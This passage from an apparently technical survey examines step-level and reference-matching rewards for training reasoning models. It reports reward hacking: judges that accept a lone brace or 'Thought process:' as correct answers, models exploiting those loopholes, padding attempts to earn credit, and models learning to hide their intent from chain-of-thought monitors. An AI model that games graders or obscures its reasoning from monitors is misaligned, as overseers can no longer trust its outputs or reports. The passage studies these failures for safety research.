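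Rahman and colleagues name step penalties as the remedy for merging and for the growth under selective credit. They give no formula, so it's hard to judge how strong the penalties must be or whether they harm solutions that need many steps. With the format rules in place, the reward based on the overall verdict averaged 47.4% on six tests, compared with 43.9% for outcome reward. On three of those tests, the selective formula scored 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. Step scores can therefore help despite the reports of hacking, but the results depend heavily on the details of the formula.

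Splitting and merging are possible because the model controls the number of steps in its attempt. It can't change the number of points in the reference solution, so a score that divides by that number is safe from both. StructReward is more vulnerable because it uses the share of the attempt's steps that match, which can reward merging steps or leaving out valid ones that the reference solution doesn't contain.

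Training can also fail when a model supplies its own references. Rahman and colleagues also tried treating the most common answer among 16 attempts as the correct one. Training collapsed after 150 updates, when the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. AutoRubric, which takes its checkpoints from a model's own attempts, prevents this by using only attempts whose answers match a known one.

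### DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding step scores

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it trained a widely used reasoning model, lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives these reasons:

- It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and labelling by people doesn't scale.
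- A learned reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek adds that its failures don't prove the approach can't work. For R1-Zero, an experimental version, it instead rewarded correct answers and the required format, and the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is strong evidence that a large model can learn to reason without step scores, though DeepSeek's early trials with smaller models brought no meaningful improvement. It is weaker evidence about problems that a model never solves, since the starting model already solved some of the AIME problems.

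A reference solution makes steps easier to define and check, because it supplies the units of credit and agreement with a known result is easier to check than the correctness of an arbitrary step. But relying on the reference also puts alternative methods at a disadvantage. DeepSeek similarly suspected that reasoning patterns defined by people would limit what the model explored, so it put no constraint on the content of the reasoning. That objection applies even more directly to reference matching than to a process reward model, which can give credit to a step no person has written down.

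### A judge that sees the answer

A language model that judges answers by comparing them with a known correct answer can be exploited during training, although *DeepSeek-R1* describes this kind of judge as a robust safeguard against reward hacking. Some of these judges accept a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) report that a small model learned to exploit such an error in 12 of their 36 main training runs.

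Lyu and colleagues had planted the tricks by replacing about a quarter of the examples in a preliminary round of fine-tuning with ones that used them. The runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation, and the original model used the tricks in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The experiment therefore shows what happens once a model has found a loophole, but provides little evidence of how often models find one unaided.

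The first trick the model exploited depended on how often it produced each trick and how often the judge accepted it. The product of these two rates correctly predicted the first exploited trick in all 12 runs, while the judge's error rate alone predicted it in six. A trainer who only tests the judge on bad answers could therefore worry about the wrong tricks.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. When the grader accepts a trick on one of these problems, that attempt is often the only one rewarded in its group, so it gets a large advantage. Partial credit has the same weakness on problems with no correct attempts. If a judge mistakenly finds a reference point in one of eight failed attempts, GRPO reinforces that attempt as strongly as if the point were really there. Fu and colleagues require their judge to quote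 the words that establish each point, which should make such mistakes rarer but can't rule them out.

Zhang treats the scores of judges and process reward models as only proxies until someone calibrates them against an intervention or actual continuations. Xiang and colleagues calibrated ExpRL's judge against actual continuations, but only repeating that check during training would show whether the model had learned to tailor its writing to the judge.

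### When the reasoning earns the reward

The reasoning that a model writes before its answer, its *chain of thought*, can reveal misconduct that is not visible in the answer. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one language model to read another's reasoning during programming tasks and detect when that model was exploiting flaws in the task instead of doing the work. Reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs, and it worked even when the monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the model it monitored.

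OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing models for reasoning that revealed bad intentions left most of the misbehavior in place and taught the models to hide their intent. Rewarding a model for how its reasoning reads can therefore change what it writes without changing what it does.

This finding concerns penalties for suspicious thoughts, but giving credit for matching a reference creates a similar incentive. Attempt A solves the rectangle problem by the alternative method and scores 3/5 under a plain count. Adding the quadratic and the line "the sides are 4 and 6" would raise its score to 5/5, although its answer doesn't depend on either. A reader could then wrongly conclude that the model had used the reference method. The shortcut rule removes this incentive for correct attempts, which get full marks anyway, but a failed attempt can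 still score higher by including results the model never used.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compares models trained with a reward that matches a task's real aim with models trained with a reward that favours something else. The flawed reward made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. The paper also cites earlier work in which models obscured their reasoning when the reward for the reasoning conflicted with the reward for the output. In reference matching, that conflict can arise whenever a model's best method for solving a problem differs from the one in the reference solution.

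One precaution is to hide the chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning. Only some of the methods in the next table could work under this rule.

| Method | What the score depends on | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised reinforcement learning, Deng and colleagues | the written step, not the private scratchpad | yes |
| Interleaved reasoning, Xie and colleagues | public partial answers | yes |
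| Marking schemes for proofs, Qu and colleagues | the proof | yes, if the grader sees only the finished proof |
| Progressive point matching and ExpRL | the model's working | only if the model writes a separate solution for the grader |
| VeriFree | the probability of the reference answer after the reasoning | partly: no grader reads the reasoning, but it determines the reward |
| Self-distillation from a reference solution | every token of the attempt | no |

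Hiding the scratchpad removes the direct reward for how it reads, but training on the public step can still change the private reasoning because the same weights produce both. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduces tests of how useful a model's reasoning is for monitoring. Running such tests before and after training with each kind of step score would show how much of the evidence used for monitoring is lost.

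The precaution also has a drawback on the hardest problems. If a model runs out of tokens while still reasoning, the grader has nothing to score, even if the model has already found several correct results. To give partial credit, the trainer would have to reserve some tokens for a written account of the model's progress, and the model could still tailor that account to the grading.
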